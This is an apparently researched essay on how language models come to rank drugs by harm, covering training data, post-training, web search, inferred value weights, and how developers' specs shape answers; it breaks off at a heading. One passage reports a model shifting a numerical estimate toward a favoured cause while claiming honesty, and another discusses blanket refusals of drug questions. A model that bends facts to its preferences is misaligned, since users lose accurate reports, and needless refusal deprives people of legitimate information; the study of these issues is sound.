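All six models in Opper's debate on long-term harm mentioned David Nutt's 2010 British study. Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Opus 4.6 also correctly quoted its scores for alcohol (72) and tobacco (26). A model could hardly work out those numbers from general knowledge of the two drugs, so they must have come from a text. That text may have been in the training data, but one model could also have copied the scores from another during the debate. Sonar Pro's reply has numbered references, which suggests that it had searched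 the web.

A model may also refer to a study without following it. GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 and Sonar Pro all referred to Nutt's ranking, which puts alcohol first, but voted for a drug other than alcohol.

Claude repeated a weakness of the study when it cited tobacco's 26 points as evidence about total harm, because that score only partly reflects how many people smoke.

The British ranking was easy to find in ordinary text long before these models existed. *Argument Generation with Retrieval, Planning, and Realization* (Hua, Hu and Wang, 2019) describes a program that writes counterarguments using about 12 million Wikipedia and news articles. For a Reddit post in favour of decriminalising all drugs, the top passage the program retrieved came from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia. The passage summarised the 2010 ranking and reported that a European study had found much the same. Developers routinely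 train models on Wikipedia, so most models have probably processed some version of this passage, but the example does not show how much any of them relies on it.

The same search found a competing ranking in a New York Times passage, which compared each drug's lethal dose with its usual dose. The safety margin was 6 for heroin, 10 for alcohol, 15 for cocaine and 1,000 for LSD or marijuana, which makes heroin the most dangerous drug on that list. A model that recalls expert opinion could therefore recall more than one ranking.

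The recall explanation only partly fits ChatGPT-4's ratings from 2023. Näslund and colleagues suggest that the model may have relied on global evidence derived from expert assessments. Its ranking of harm to society matched the Swedish medical students' ranking for the world but not for Sweden, which none of the panels had covered on its own. A model drawing on a published global ranking would be expected to show this pattern. But the students produced the same global order, presumably without having memorised a panel's scores, so general knowledge may be enough, although the researchers could not rule out that some students had consulted ChatGPT. Simple copying also doesn't explain ChatGPT's low rating for cannabis.

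Recall matters because it reduces what a match between a model and a panel is worth. Suppose a panel has judged that one drug causes more dependence than another, and a model agrees. If the model had drawn on separate evidence, it might agree 80% of the time when the panel was right and 20% of the time when the panel was wrong. Agreement would then be four times as likely if the panel was right. Now suppose that the model simply repeats the panel's judgement with probability *c*, and draws on separate evidence the rest of the time. The ratio becomes

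(*c* + 0.8(1 − *c*)) / (*c* + 0.2(1 − *c*)).

With a *c* of 0.5 the ratio falls to 1.5, and with a *c* of 0.9 it falls to about 1.07, so the model's agreement is almost no evidence. Nobody knows the value of *c* for drug rankings, and until someone measures it, we can't treat a match with the experts as independent confirmation of their ranking. Asking more models doesn't help if they all learned from the same article.

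### Popular attitudes in the training text

Ordinary writing contains a lot of information about how dangerous people think things are, even when it includes no ratings. In *Predicting Risk Perception* (2019), the psychologist Sudeep Bhatia represented each risk by the words that tend to appear around it, then fitted a statistical model to predict people's risk ratings from these patterns. The model could also predict ratings for risks he had left out of the fitting.

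Hussain, Mata and Wulff repeated the exercise with 1,004 risks in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (2024). Word2Vec, an early method of turning words into lists of numbers, explained 71.8% of the variation in average ratings. BERT, a more advanced language model, explained 67.7%. The best single predictor based on language used the words people gave in response to a cue word. It explained 74.9%, although it learned from about 100,000 times less material.

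These results show that text reflects popular attitudes, but not that a chatbot uses this information to rank drugs. The researchers had to use people's ratings to fit the conversion. Many popular beliefs about risk are also true, so some of the predictive power must come from facts about the risks.

*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that the internal representations of large language models also account for much of the variation in people's perception of risk. Chat models can also rate risks directly, and their ratings can differ from the public's. Liu, Guo and Wan, psychologists at Tsinghua University, compared how 30 runs of GPT-4 and 60 people rated the risks of 60 health behaviours. GPT-4 overestimated the risks because it exaggerated how bad the outcomes would be, not how likely they were. Training on medical writing or post-training that rewards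 caution could explain this.

More direct signs of popular attitudes appear in what models write about people with alcohol dependence. *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026) examined models' written reasoning about people with various psychological conditions. It found that models assumed the person was dangerous mostly in cases of schizophrenia and alcohol dependence, in line with well-known public stereotypes. Popular attitudes could therefore push alcohol up a ranking as well as down, because many people enjoy drinking but see people who are dependent on alcohol as dangerous.

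The law can also shape what people write about a drug. In *Status quo bias drives public support for drug policy in the USA*, Hamrak and Simonovits (2026) asked 2,016 Americans which of 13 real drugs should be legal. Support for legal alcohol exceeded support for legal MDMA (ecstasy) by 71 percentage points, although experts rate MDMA as less harmful. The respondents also judged hypothetical drugs with randomly chosen harms and effects. The researchers used these answers to estimate how much support a nameless drug would get if it had the properties of, say, alcohol.

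Aspirin, tobacco and alcohol each had 24 to 62 points more support than invented, unnamed drugs with equivalent profiles. Psilocybin, LSD, heroin, cocaine and MDMA had 8 to 19 points less. Hamrak and Simonovits call this status quo bias, meaning that current law shifts people's opinions in its favour. The law probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because a real name also brings to mind tastes, customs and personal experience that the invented profiles left out. Methamphetamine, for example, had slightly more support under its own name despite being illegal.

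A follow-up survey of 3,037 people measured judgements of harm as well as support for legality. On a 100-point scale, respondents rated the physical and psychological harms of alcohol 17 points lower than experts did, and those of MDMA 21 points higher. Hamrak and Simonovits suggest that when a drug is illegal, most people learn about it from news stories about abuse and crime. If so, a ban can influence a model's training text even where that text never mentions the law.

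A model that had absorbed these attitudes should rank alcohol as less harmful than experts do, and MDMA and psychedelics as more harmful. ChatGPT-4's 2023 ratings did not fit this pattern, since they were high for alcohol and lowest for psychedelics. Its low rating for cannabis fits better, because cannabis had 23 points more support in the American survey than an equivalent drug that wasn't named, but one drug is weak evidence. For most drugs, expert writing seems a more likely source of that model's ratings than popular opinion.

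### What post-training changes

None of the available comparisons of models before and after post-training asked about drugs, so they are only indirect evidence. They start from a base model, which has learned from text but has had no post-training. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) explains that a tendency already present in the base model comes from the earlier training, while one that appears only afterwards points to post-training.

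Much of a model's moral outlook seems to form before post-training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how base models and their post-trained versions represent moral language internally. The base models already distinguished kinds of moral language in ways that matched human labels. Post-training altered these representations selectively, and the changes varied between model families.

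Attitudes to risk show a similar pattern. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) gave models a 13-question test of their appetite for financial risk. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 27.8 before post-training to 25.6 after it, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 26.9 to 22.7. All four scores count as average. The bigger change was that the models chose between gambles more regularly. The best-fitting formula predicted 70% of Llama's choices before post-training and 94% after it, while for Qwen the figure rose from 75% to 83%. Post-training might likewise make a drug ranking steadier without changing the order much.

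Post-training can have a larger effect when the training examples take sides. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked four small models 550 questions on contested topics at many points during post-training. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate example answers, and it usually set the model's stance early on. When the examples came from real conversations with GPT-3.5, Llama-3-3B's average probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points. With a different set of examples, it rose by only one point, and the probability of an answer supporting immigration rose by 15.

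The next stage, preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. Bhatia and Nayak's team concluded that it rarely changes a model's values, because the two answers in standard datasets tend to take the same side. That conclusion looks a little strong, since one of the three methods tested raised support for action on climate change by 27 points.

Post-training can also exaggerate a majority view. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three base models on survey questions for which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They varied each group's share of the training examples from 0% to 100%. On the questions covered in training, the models leaned further towards the larger group than the examples did. The lean also spread, more weakly, to questions not covered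 in training. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed closer to the mix in the training examples.

If 70% of a developer's relevant examples treat alcohol as worse than cannabis, the finished model might rank alcohol as worse well over 70% of the time. Even without examples about drugs, a developer could shift the ranking slightly through examples on related subjects, such as public health or personal freedom.

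Liu, Xu and colleagues also found that leanings can pass from one model to another. They trained small models on the output of larger ones, a common way to make cheaper models. The small models picked up the larger models' leanings even though the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. Two chatbots could therefore agree about drugs because one was trained on the other's output, which is another reason not to count their agreement as two separate opinions.

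All of these experiments used models with published weights, most of them small. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the base versions of their leading models, so outsiders cannot run the same comparison on the chatbots most people use.

### What web search changes

Web search could change a ranking by changing which source the model reads. The British study would point to alcohol as the most harmful drug, the American one to fentanyl, and a page of global death tolls to tobacco. *What do AI assistants tell users about tobacco harm*, an audit of four assistants' answers on nicotine, raises a similar possibility. The World Health Organization and Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, sometimes make very different claims about vaping, so an answer may depend on which of them a search finds. The auditor planned to record whether each assistant searched the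 web but forgot, so the audit can't test this.

Web search can change a model's numerical estimates, often for the worse. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) had four models estimate quantities with and without it. Estimates made with search were closer to the truth in only about 40% of comparisons, and in 25% of those that used data from a US health survey. Claude Sonnet's median error rose by 140% with search. Only GPT-5.2, the weakest of the four without search, seemed to improve, and that could be chance. The test was preliminary, with 25 questions per dataset, but it suggests that a model that knows drug harms well could give a worse ranking after reading a few web pages.

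Tests of longer answers found smaller effects. In *PanCanBench* (2026), search did not significantly improve answers from GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about pancreatic cancer. With search, models sometimes left out important information that they had included without it. *WildSEEK* (2026) also found no meaningful gain in factual accuracy. Search did not make answers less centred on the United States overall, although it did for Gemini 3.1. A US-centred drug ranking might focus on fentanyl, which may not be what a user in Portugal wants.

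Search may also make a model less likely to notice that a question is incomplete. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search helped models answer questions that had an answer but made them worse at declining to answer questions that had none. The problem was greatest for questions that lacked necessary context. "Which drug is the most harmful?" lacks such context, but a search will still find pages that answer it.

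Answers based on web search can also sound more certain. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared GPT without search with two search-based systems, one of them Google's AI Overviews. For every 100 tentative words such as "perhaps", GPT without search used 39 words of certainty such as "always", and the search systems used 49. A ranking taken from one web page could therefore be expressed with less doubt than one the model produced from memory.

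### Experiments that would separate the sources

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that traces a model's drug ranking to its source. Researchers have compared models with and without search, and before and after post-training, but on other subjects. They have also asked about invented drugs, but they asked people rather than models.

The easiest way to test where a drug ranking comes from is to switch search off. Researchers would ask the same model for the same ranking many times with search on and many times with it off, and save the pages it retrieved. If alcohol came first without search and fentanyl came first whenever the model had found the American study, that study would clearly be the source of the change. If the order stayed the same, the ranking must come from training, though the test could not show which stage of training.

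Comparing a model before and after post-training would narrow that down, but base models are hard to test because they continue text and do not reliably answer questions. Researchers would instead measure how likely each drug's name is to follow a phrase such as "The most harmful drug is". They would need to use the same phrase for both versions, because small differences in wording can matter. In *Principled Under Pressure*, addressing the base model as "you" made it more likely to choose a rule-breaking option.

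Researchers could borrow the design of Hamrak and Simonovits and ask models to rate invented drugs by harm instead of legality. They would describe many nameless drugs with random levels of overdose risk, dependence, violence and other properties, and estimate how much each property affects a model's ratings. They could then predict the model's rating for a nameless drug with alcohol's properties. If the prediction was 6 out of 10 and the model gave alcohol itself 8, the name would account for two points. The name-swap test by Martin Lopez and colleagues is the closest test so far, but in it GPT-4o looked for symptoms of addiction instead of rating harm.

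The same design could test whether factors other than harm affect a model's harm ratings. With harm held constant, the American respondents were 14.5 points more willing to legalise a depressant than a psychedelic. If a model rated unnamed psychedelics as more harmful than equally dangerous depressants, that would suggest a similar bias, and recall of a drug's name could not explain it.

The most direct test of recall would be to have a model rank drugs that no panel has ranked. The United Nations has counted more than 1,000 new psychoactive substances since 2013, so there are many candidates. Researchers would give the model the known facts about several of them and ask for a ranking, then have a new panel rank the same drugs without seeing the model's answer. If the model matched panels closely on familiar drugs but poorly on new ones, its success on the familiar drugs probably depended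 heavily on memory.

The 2026 American ranking allows a quicker version of this test. A model trained only on text from before the results became public could not have memorised them. Researchers could turn off search and ask such a model to rank drugs by the harm they do in the United States. If it put alcohol first, followed by heroin and crack, it would seem to be recalling the British study. If it put fentanyl first and alcohol about fifth, that would suggest it had worked out the order from what it knew about American drug use.

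## What values can be inferred from a ranking, and are they the model's own?

A model that works out its own drug ranking has to weigh harms such as overdose deaths, dependence, crime and family breakdown against one another. The ranking sometimes shows roughly how the model must have weighed them, but it is much harder to show that the model has values in that proportion, or any values at all.

### Why "harmful" is partly a value judgement

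Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates something. Bernard Williams popularised the term in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* in 1985, with examples such as courage, treachery and brutality. Calling an attack brutal describes how violent it was and condemns it. "Harmful" works in a similar way. Many coffee drinkers depend on caffeine and get headaches without it, but few people regard this as a serious harm. Someone who does may agree with the others about the effects of caffeine and disagree only about how bad they are.

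Philosophers disagree about whether the description and the evaluation in a thick concept can be separated. R. M. Hare thought that a thick concept was a plain description with an attitude attached. John McDowell objected that people who did not grasp the attitude could not predict which new cases the word would apply to. MCDA depends on something like Hare's view being right about drug harms, because it puts most of the description into the scores and most of the evaluation into the weights.

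In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls a hypothesis a "mixed claim" if it proposes a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a value judgement. "Long commutes reduce well-being" would be a mixed claim, because data on commuters can test it only after someone has decided what counts as well-being. "Alcohol does more harm than heroin in Britain" would be another. Alexandrova would let scientists keep making such claims, but she wants them to state the value judgements openly and consult the people those judgements affect.

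The opposing view is that a ranking becomes a factual matter once someone has fixed the criteria and weights. Ernest Nagel's distinction between "characterising" and "appraising" judgements in *The Structure of Science* (1961) supports this view. A physiologist can characterise an animal as anaemic without appraising anaemia as good or bad. Similarly, anyone can check that alcohol comes first on the British panel's scores and weights, even if they find the weights absurd.

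Nagel's distinction works well for the statement "On these weights, alcohol scores highest". But a chatbot that answers "alcohol" seldom states any weights, so there is no fixed definition of harm against which to check its answer. The scores themselves also involve some evaluation, as the ACMD acknowledged.

### From a ranking to a range of weights

When an answer doesn't include weights, researchers can try to infer them, for example by using the British panel's 2010 part scores and a number *w* that multiplies the panel's weight on harm to others. With those scores, the earlier calculation shows that placing alcohol above heroin requires a *w* above 0.32, and the full order alcohol, heroin, crack requires a *w* above 0.75.

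The order doesn't determine *w* precisely, because values of 0.8 and 8 both fit the full order. A *w* of 8 would mean giving harm to others eight times as much weight as the panel did. The order also doesn't show how the model weighs crime against injury, because *w* raises or lowers the weight of all harms to others together.

Asking a model whether alcohol is worse than cannabis does not help to infer *w*, because alcohol scores higher at any value of *w*. Cannabis scored 20 points in total, so neither of its two parts can exceed 20, while alcohol scored 26 for harm to users and 46 for harm to others. Tobacco scored 26 in total, so it cannot score higher than alcohol either, and no value of *w* would explain the two votes for tobacco in Opper's debate. Those votes rested mainly on total deaths.

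Changing the facts in the prompt would narrow the range. Researchers could describe the harms of alcohol and heroin at the levels behind the British scores, then reduce alcohol's harm to others step by step until the model ranked heroin higher. If the switch comes when alcohol's score for harm to others would be *x*, the drugs tie at 26 + *xw* = 34 + 21*w*, so

w = 8 / (x − 21).

| Alcohol's score for harm to others when heroin overtakes it | Implied *w* |
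|---|---|
| 45 | 0.33 |
| 37 | 0.5 |
| 29 | 1 |
| 25 | 2 |

A model that switched at 29 would be giving harm to others the same weight as the British panel did. The prompt would have to describe the harms without giving the points, because a model given the points would probably just add them up.

### How a factual error can look like a value

These calculations fail if the model assumes different scores from the panel's. Alcohol ranks above heroin whenever

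w × (alcohol's lead in harm to others) > heroin's lead in harm to users.

On the British scores, alcohol leads heroin by 25 on harm to others, and heroin leads alcohol by 8 on harm to users. Suppose a model has a *w* of 1, the same as the panel's, but underestimates drunken violence and drink-driving, and so would give alcohol 25 for harm to others instead of 46. Its totals are then 51 for alcohol and 55 for heroin, so it ranks heroin higher. A researcher who assumed that the model's scores matched the British ones would infer a *w* below 0.32 and wrongly conclude that the model gives little weight to harm to others, when its actual error is about how much harm alcohol does.

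Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, dealt with the same problem in medical diagnosis. They wanted to know how much worse models considered a missed illness than a false alarm. If a model diagnoses an illness that it thinks has a 10% chance of being present, it must consider a missed case more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. If it thinks the chance is 50%, the same diagnosis shows only that it considers a missed case worse. (This leaves out the option of deferring the decision, which the models also had.)

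Yamin and colleagues therefore asked each model for the probability and the diagnosis separately, and used both to estimate how heavily it weighed each kind of error. They tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Many of the decisions fitted the estimated weightings, but the models did poorly at describing those weightings when asked.

Researchers could do the same with drugs by asking a model for its own estimates of deaths, dependence and violence, then calculating *w* from those figures. But the estimates may be inconsistent with each other. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) had models judge how much a person would pay for various items. If someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should pay $10 to swap the second for the first. The models' numbers broke rules like this one, and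 the researchers concluded that no single scale of value could summarise them faithfully. Those judgements concerned other people's preferences, but a model's scores for drug harms could be inconsistent in the same way.

A model's values can also influence its factual estimates. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user asked models for the most accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that money would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates shifted towards the good cause. In one run, where the good cause needed an estimate below 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, then revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, all while insisting that its answer was honest.

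A model that disapproved of drinking might likewise overestimate the deaths from alcohol. The calculation of *w* would then count the disapproval as a belief about deaths. Betley and colleagues note that many of the biases they found were small. They also warn that researchers can attribute the wrong values to a model, and do not assume that a model that pursued a value in one test pursues it everywhere.

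### Reporting a ranking, following weights and holding values

A drug ranking could be evidence for three different claims about a model, and each needs its own kind of support.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model reports a ranking that others made | It matches published rankings on the drugs they cover but not on new ones, and keeps the published order when a prompt changes the facts |
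| Its answers follow a stable pattern of weights | One set of weights predicts its answers to new comparisons, however researchers word them |
| It holds those weights as values that guide its other behaviour | The same weights predict what it does in tasks that don't ask for a ranking |

More than one of these claims can be true of the same model. It might learn a panel's weights from an article and then apply them to drugs the panel never considered.

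Changing one fact in the prompt could often show whether a model is recalling a published ranking or weighing the harms itself. Suppose a prompt describes a country where alcohol does half as much harm to others as in Britain and everything else is the same. Alcohol's total becomes 26 + 23*w*, which exceeds heroin's 34 + 21*w* only if *w* is above 4. A model that weighs harms in anything like the panel's proportions should therefore rank heroin higher. If it still puts alcohol first, it is probably repeating the published order, unless it gives very heavy weight to harm to others or doesn't accept the premise.

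The best way to test whether a model weighs qualities consistently is to predict its choices. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, gave four fairly small models, including GPT-5-mini, pairs of options that differed on four qualities. In one set, the options were medicines that differed in efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients would keep taking them. They used each model's choices on 400 problems to estimate how much weight it gave each quality, then used those weights to predict its choices on 100 new problems. Across all topics, the predictions were right 80.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

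The models were worse at explaining their choices. When asked which quality had mattered most, they named the one that had the most influence under the estimated weights only 61% of the time. Some of the mismatches may come from errors in those estimates, but the result is still a reason to estimate a model's weights from many choices instead of asking the model for them.

### Coherent preferences, or an effect of the question?

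The best-known evidence that models have values of their own comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They presented each pair in both orders and usually repeated each prompt ten times. They then gave every outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*), which measures how much the model prefers it, and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

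P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If the two averages are equal, the probability is 50%, and it approaches 100% as the gap between them grows.

Random choices would form a cycle in 25% of triples, but the largest models' choices did so in fewer than 1%. The utilities also predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the preferences were disturbing; for example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers concluded that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense".

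In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) suspected that the result about lives came from forcing the model to choose. They had GPT-4o compare 11 countries in pairs, using either a four-point scale or a five-point scale with a neutral option. Its answers favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale, much as in the earlier study, but were "No preference" for every pair on the five-point scale.

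Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of the words, often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. They argue that such preferences are largely produced by how researchers ask for them, but acknowledge that their experiments were limited and that stable preferences may exist in narrower settings.

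*Utility Engineering* had found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or relabelled the options. But every version still forced a choice between two outcomes, so these checks do not answer the objection about neutrality. The researchers had also argued that a model that always answers "A", whichever outcome comes first, is expressing indifference, so they averaged over both orders. They do not appear to have published a reply to Khan and colleagues.

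GPT-4o's neutral answers do not prove that it values all lives equally. It may have learned that "No preference" is the acceptable answer to a question about nationality, and may still favor some nationalities when that answer is unavailable. Mazeika and colleagues noted that the model might deny such a preference if asked directly.

The forced choices also do not show that the lean is large. The ten-to-one figure comes from a formula that gives saving *N* lives in a country a utility of *a* ln(*N*) + *b*. If two countries have the same *a* but their values of *b* differ by *g*, the exchange rate between them is exp(*g*/*a*). To take invented numbers, a *g* of 0.23 gives a rate of about 1.3 lives to one if *a* is 1, but about ten to one if *a* is 0.1. A slight lean can therefore produce a large exchange rate if the model barely responds to the number of lives.

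Forcing a model to choose between alcohol and heroin could also turn a slight lean into a firm ranking. A fairer test would add "about equally harmful" and "it depends on which harms count" as separate answers, because a model that gives the second isn't rating the drugs as equally harmful.

### Do measured preferences guide anything else?

A value should affect more than a model's answers to questions about values. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first confirmed that the models chose coherently between outcomes, as *Utility Engineering* had found. Utilities fitted to some of the choices correctly predicted 94.4% of the others.

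They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them in each prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Other models judged the texts without seeing these promises. Texts written for an outcome the writer had ranked highly beat versions written for a low-ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

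A direct appeal for effort raised the win rate to 76.8%, so the models could have written better. But they may have learned to do a task equally well whoever benefits, as a conscientious translator would, so failing to work harder for a favourite cause is weak evidence that a model has no values. In another test, models wrote worse texts when the money would go to a clearly harmful cause, and these texts won only 40.5% of comparisons with a version that mentioned no cause. An aversion to harm may therefore guide what models do, even if their finer preferences don't.

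*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that preferences also changed between settings. Models weighted environmental outcomes heavily when answering questions designed to measure preferences, but much less when playing strategic games. Similarly, a model might weight harm to others heavily when ranking drugs, but lightly when advising someone who wants to drive home from a party.

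Choices seem more revealing when the model has to act on them. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models chose between two questions and then had to answer the one they picked. More capable models produced fewer cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. The correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67, or −0.60 without the models that strongly favoured one position. For choices between workplace tasks, removing such models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which could easily be chance.

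The models also tended to avoid questions that called for ethical judgements or had honest answers the user would not welcome. Such a preference could affect a drug ranking even though it isn't about drugs. For example, a model might rate alcohol as less harmful when the user obviously enjoys drinking.

*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, July 2026) provides the best evidence for a stable disposition across different tasks. Six models and 100 people flew a simulated drone, assessed emergency patients and invested money. Participants rated the danger of each situation from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted their decisions into five categories from cautious to bold. They then measured how bold each model was at a given level of perceived danger, which separates misjudging a risk from being willing to take it. Interpreting a drug ranking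 requires the same distinction, between what a model believes about each drug's harms and how much weight it gives them.

Five of the six models had the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. The exception was Grok 4, which was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, Kendall's tau between the drone task and each of the others was only 0.33. Sun and colleagues left it out and reported perfect agreement. Luck is an unlikely explanation for that agreement, although the omission looks convenient. If the orders were random, five models chosen in advance would match in all three tasks once in 14,400 times (120²). Allowing the researchers to drop any one of the six raises this to at most once in 2,400.

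A stable order among models doesn't mean that each model's attitude to risk stays the same. All of them could take more risks with money than with patients and still rank in the same order, and the thresholds at which they took risks varied between tasks. In the drone task, the models gave their danger ratings after the flight, so their decisions may have influenced those ratings.

Nobody seems to have run a comparable study on drug harms. Researchers could estimate each model's *w* from its drug rankings, then ask it to divide a budget between preventing overdoses and preventing drink-driving deaths. The prompt would need to state how many lives each programme saves per dollar. If models with a higher *w* consistently gave more to the drink-driving programme, that would be evidence that the weights affect more than rankings.

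### Why consistency does not settle the question

A model can be perfectly consistent without weighing anything. If it has memorised the British ranking, it will put alcohol first in every run and the calculation will give a *w* above 0.75 each time, but that figure describes the panel that met in 2010. But people also learn many of their values from what they read and hear, so a model could hold weights it learned from a text. It matters more whether the model applies them where no text supplies the answer.

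A model with fixed weights can also give inconsistent answers, because it may take a vague question to mean per-user harm in one run and population harm in the next. Ambiguity would not explain inconsistency caused by reversing a list of survey answers, as Khan and colleagues did, because the question still means the same thing. If a model's drug ranking kept changing with such edits even when the prompt specified whose harm counts, it would be hard to argue that the model has stable weights. It might still have other values, such as the aversion to harmful causes that Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest.

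The amount of evidence needed also depends on what it means to have a value. Freedman and Toni draw on a philosophical view that believing something consists of stable patterns in behaviour, whatever produces them. If values work the same way, a model that weighted harms consistently across rankings, advice and budgets would have values, at least to some degree. Anyone who thinks that valuing something requires feelings would need evidence that no drug ranking can provide.

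## How should a model answer a request to rank drugs?

A model has to respond to a request for a drug ranking whether or not it has values of its own. If a user types only "Rank alcohol, heroin, cannabis and tobacco by harm", the model could give one ranking without explanation, give separate rankings for different meanings of harm, ask what the user means, or refuse.

### Four possible answers

A single list is the quickest answer to read and looks the clearest, but it is the least honest of the three that engage with the question, because it presents the model's choice of weights as a fact about drugs. Someone deciding what to take at a party and someone planning a health budget would get the same list, which would probably mislead one of them.

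Separate rankings avoid that problem. A short version might read:

> It depends on which harm you mean. Heroin carries the highest risk of death from a single session, followed by alcohol, while cannabis and tobacco very rarely kill this way. Tobacco causes the most deaths worldwide each year, followed by alcohol, heroin and cannabis. In 2010, a British expert panel ranked alcohol as the most harmful to people other than the user, followed by heroin, then tobacco and cannabis, though this order could differ elsewhere. I haven't combined these rankings because that would mean deciding how much each kind of harm matters.

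This takes longer to read, and a hurried user may stop after the first ranking. But it shows which comparisons depend on values. Alcohol and heroin rank above cannabis on all three measures, so no way of weighting these measures would put cannabis above either of them. Alcohol, heroin and tobacco each come first on one measure, so the order of any two of them depends on how the measures are weighted. The model still had to choose the measures, and it left out dependence, which would count heavily against tobacco.

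A model can ask "Do you mean the risk to you, or the damage to society?" This works well if the user has a purpose in mind and replies. But many people won't know that the ranking depends on which harm they mean until they have seen the order change, and some will give up. A model can also give both rankings and then ask which one matters to the user.

A refusal is clear and contains no false ranking, but it can wrongly suggest that nobody can compare the drugs or that comparing them is dangerous. It also leaves the user to look for an answer elsewhere, and about a third of the young American adults surveyed in April 2026 had asked AI about drugs or alcohol. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI* calls a blanket refusal to discuss drug interactions "an abdication that drives patients toward less reliable sources". A request for a ranking is seldom as urgent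 as a question about an interaction, but answering it carries less risk because a ranking gives no instructions for taking drugs.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), approaching questions objectively remains one of the stronger defaults. Users can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer one from what it thinks they want to hear. A user could therefore ask for a ranking from an emergency doctor's point of view, but the model should not rank alcohol as less harmful because the user has spoken fondly of wine.

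Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that under the revised Spec, a model given an ambiguous request should cover every reading if possible and ask for clarification when it needs to. For a request to rank drugs, this favours a separate list for each reading.

The Spec warns against a model that "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment" on risky personal choices. The model can point out consequences the user has overlooked, but the decision stays with the user. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly says that a model asked for a tobacco company's business plan should write one without first demanding an ethical justification. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also promised ChatGPT users "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information", and Mowshowitz notes that the 2026 revision left this commitment and the others grouped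 with it unchanged.

None of these principles determines how much a death should count compared with a case of dependence. OpenAI accepts the general point that making a model more intelligent does not settle how it should weigh one value against another.

The wording of the Spec leaves room for interpretation too. In 2025 OpenAI had models rank answers by how well they followed the Spec, and warned that the results would depend partly on which model did the ranking because the Spec was "inherently underspecified". Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples added in 2026 have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company is also asking the public where they disagree with the balance the Spec strikes.

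Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models is a document it calls a constitution. Mowshowitz says OpenAI relies on rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. But the version Anthropic published in January 2026 gives much the same guidance as OpenAI's on contested questions. Claude should give balanced information and generally keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. This reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should speak plainly. A drug ranking involves both kinds of question, so Claude should say without hedging that heroin is more likely than cannabis to kill by overdose, but not that overdoses matter more than drunken violence.

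Under the constitution, Claude should also lean towards a person's autonomy when they want help with something legal that endangers only themselves. Taking heroin is illegal in most places, and heavy drinking often endangers other people, so neither fully fits that description. But someone who asks for a comparison is asking for information, which they may want to help them avoid the more dangerous drug.

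### Whose weights should the model use?

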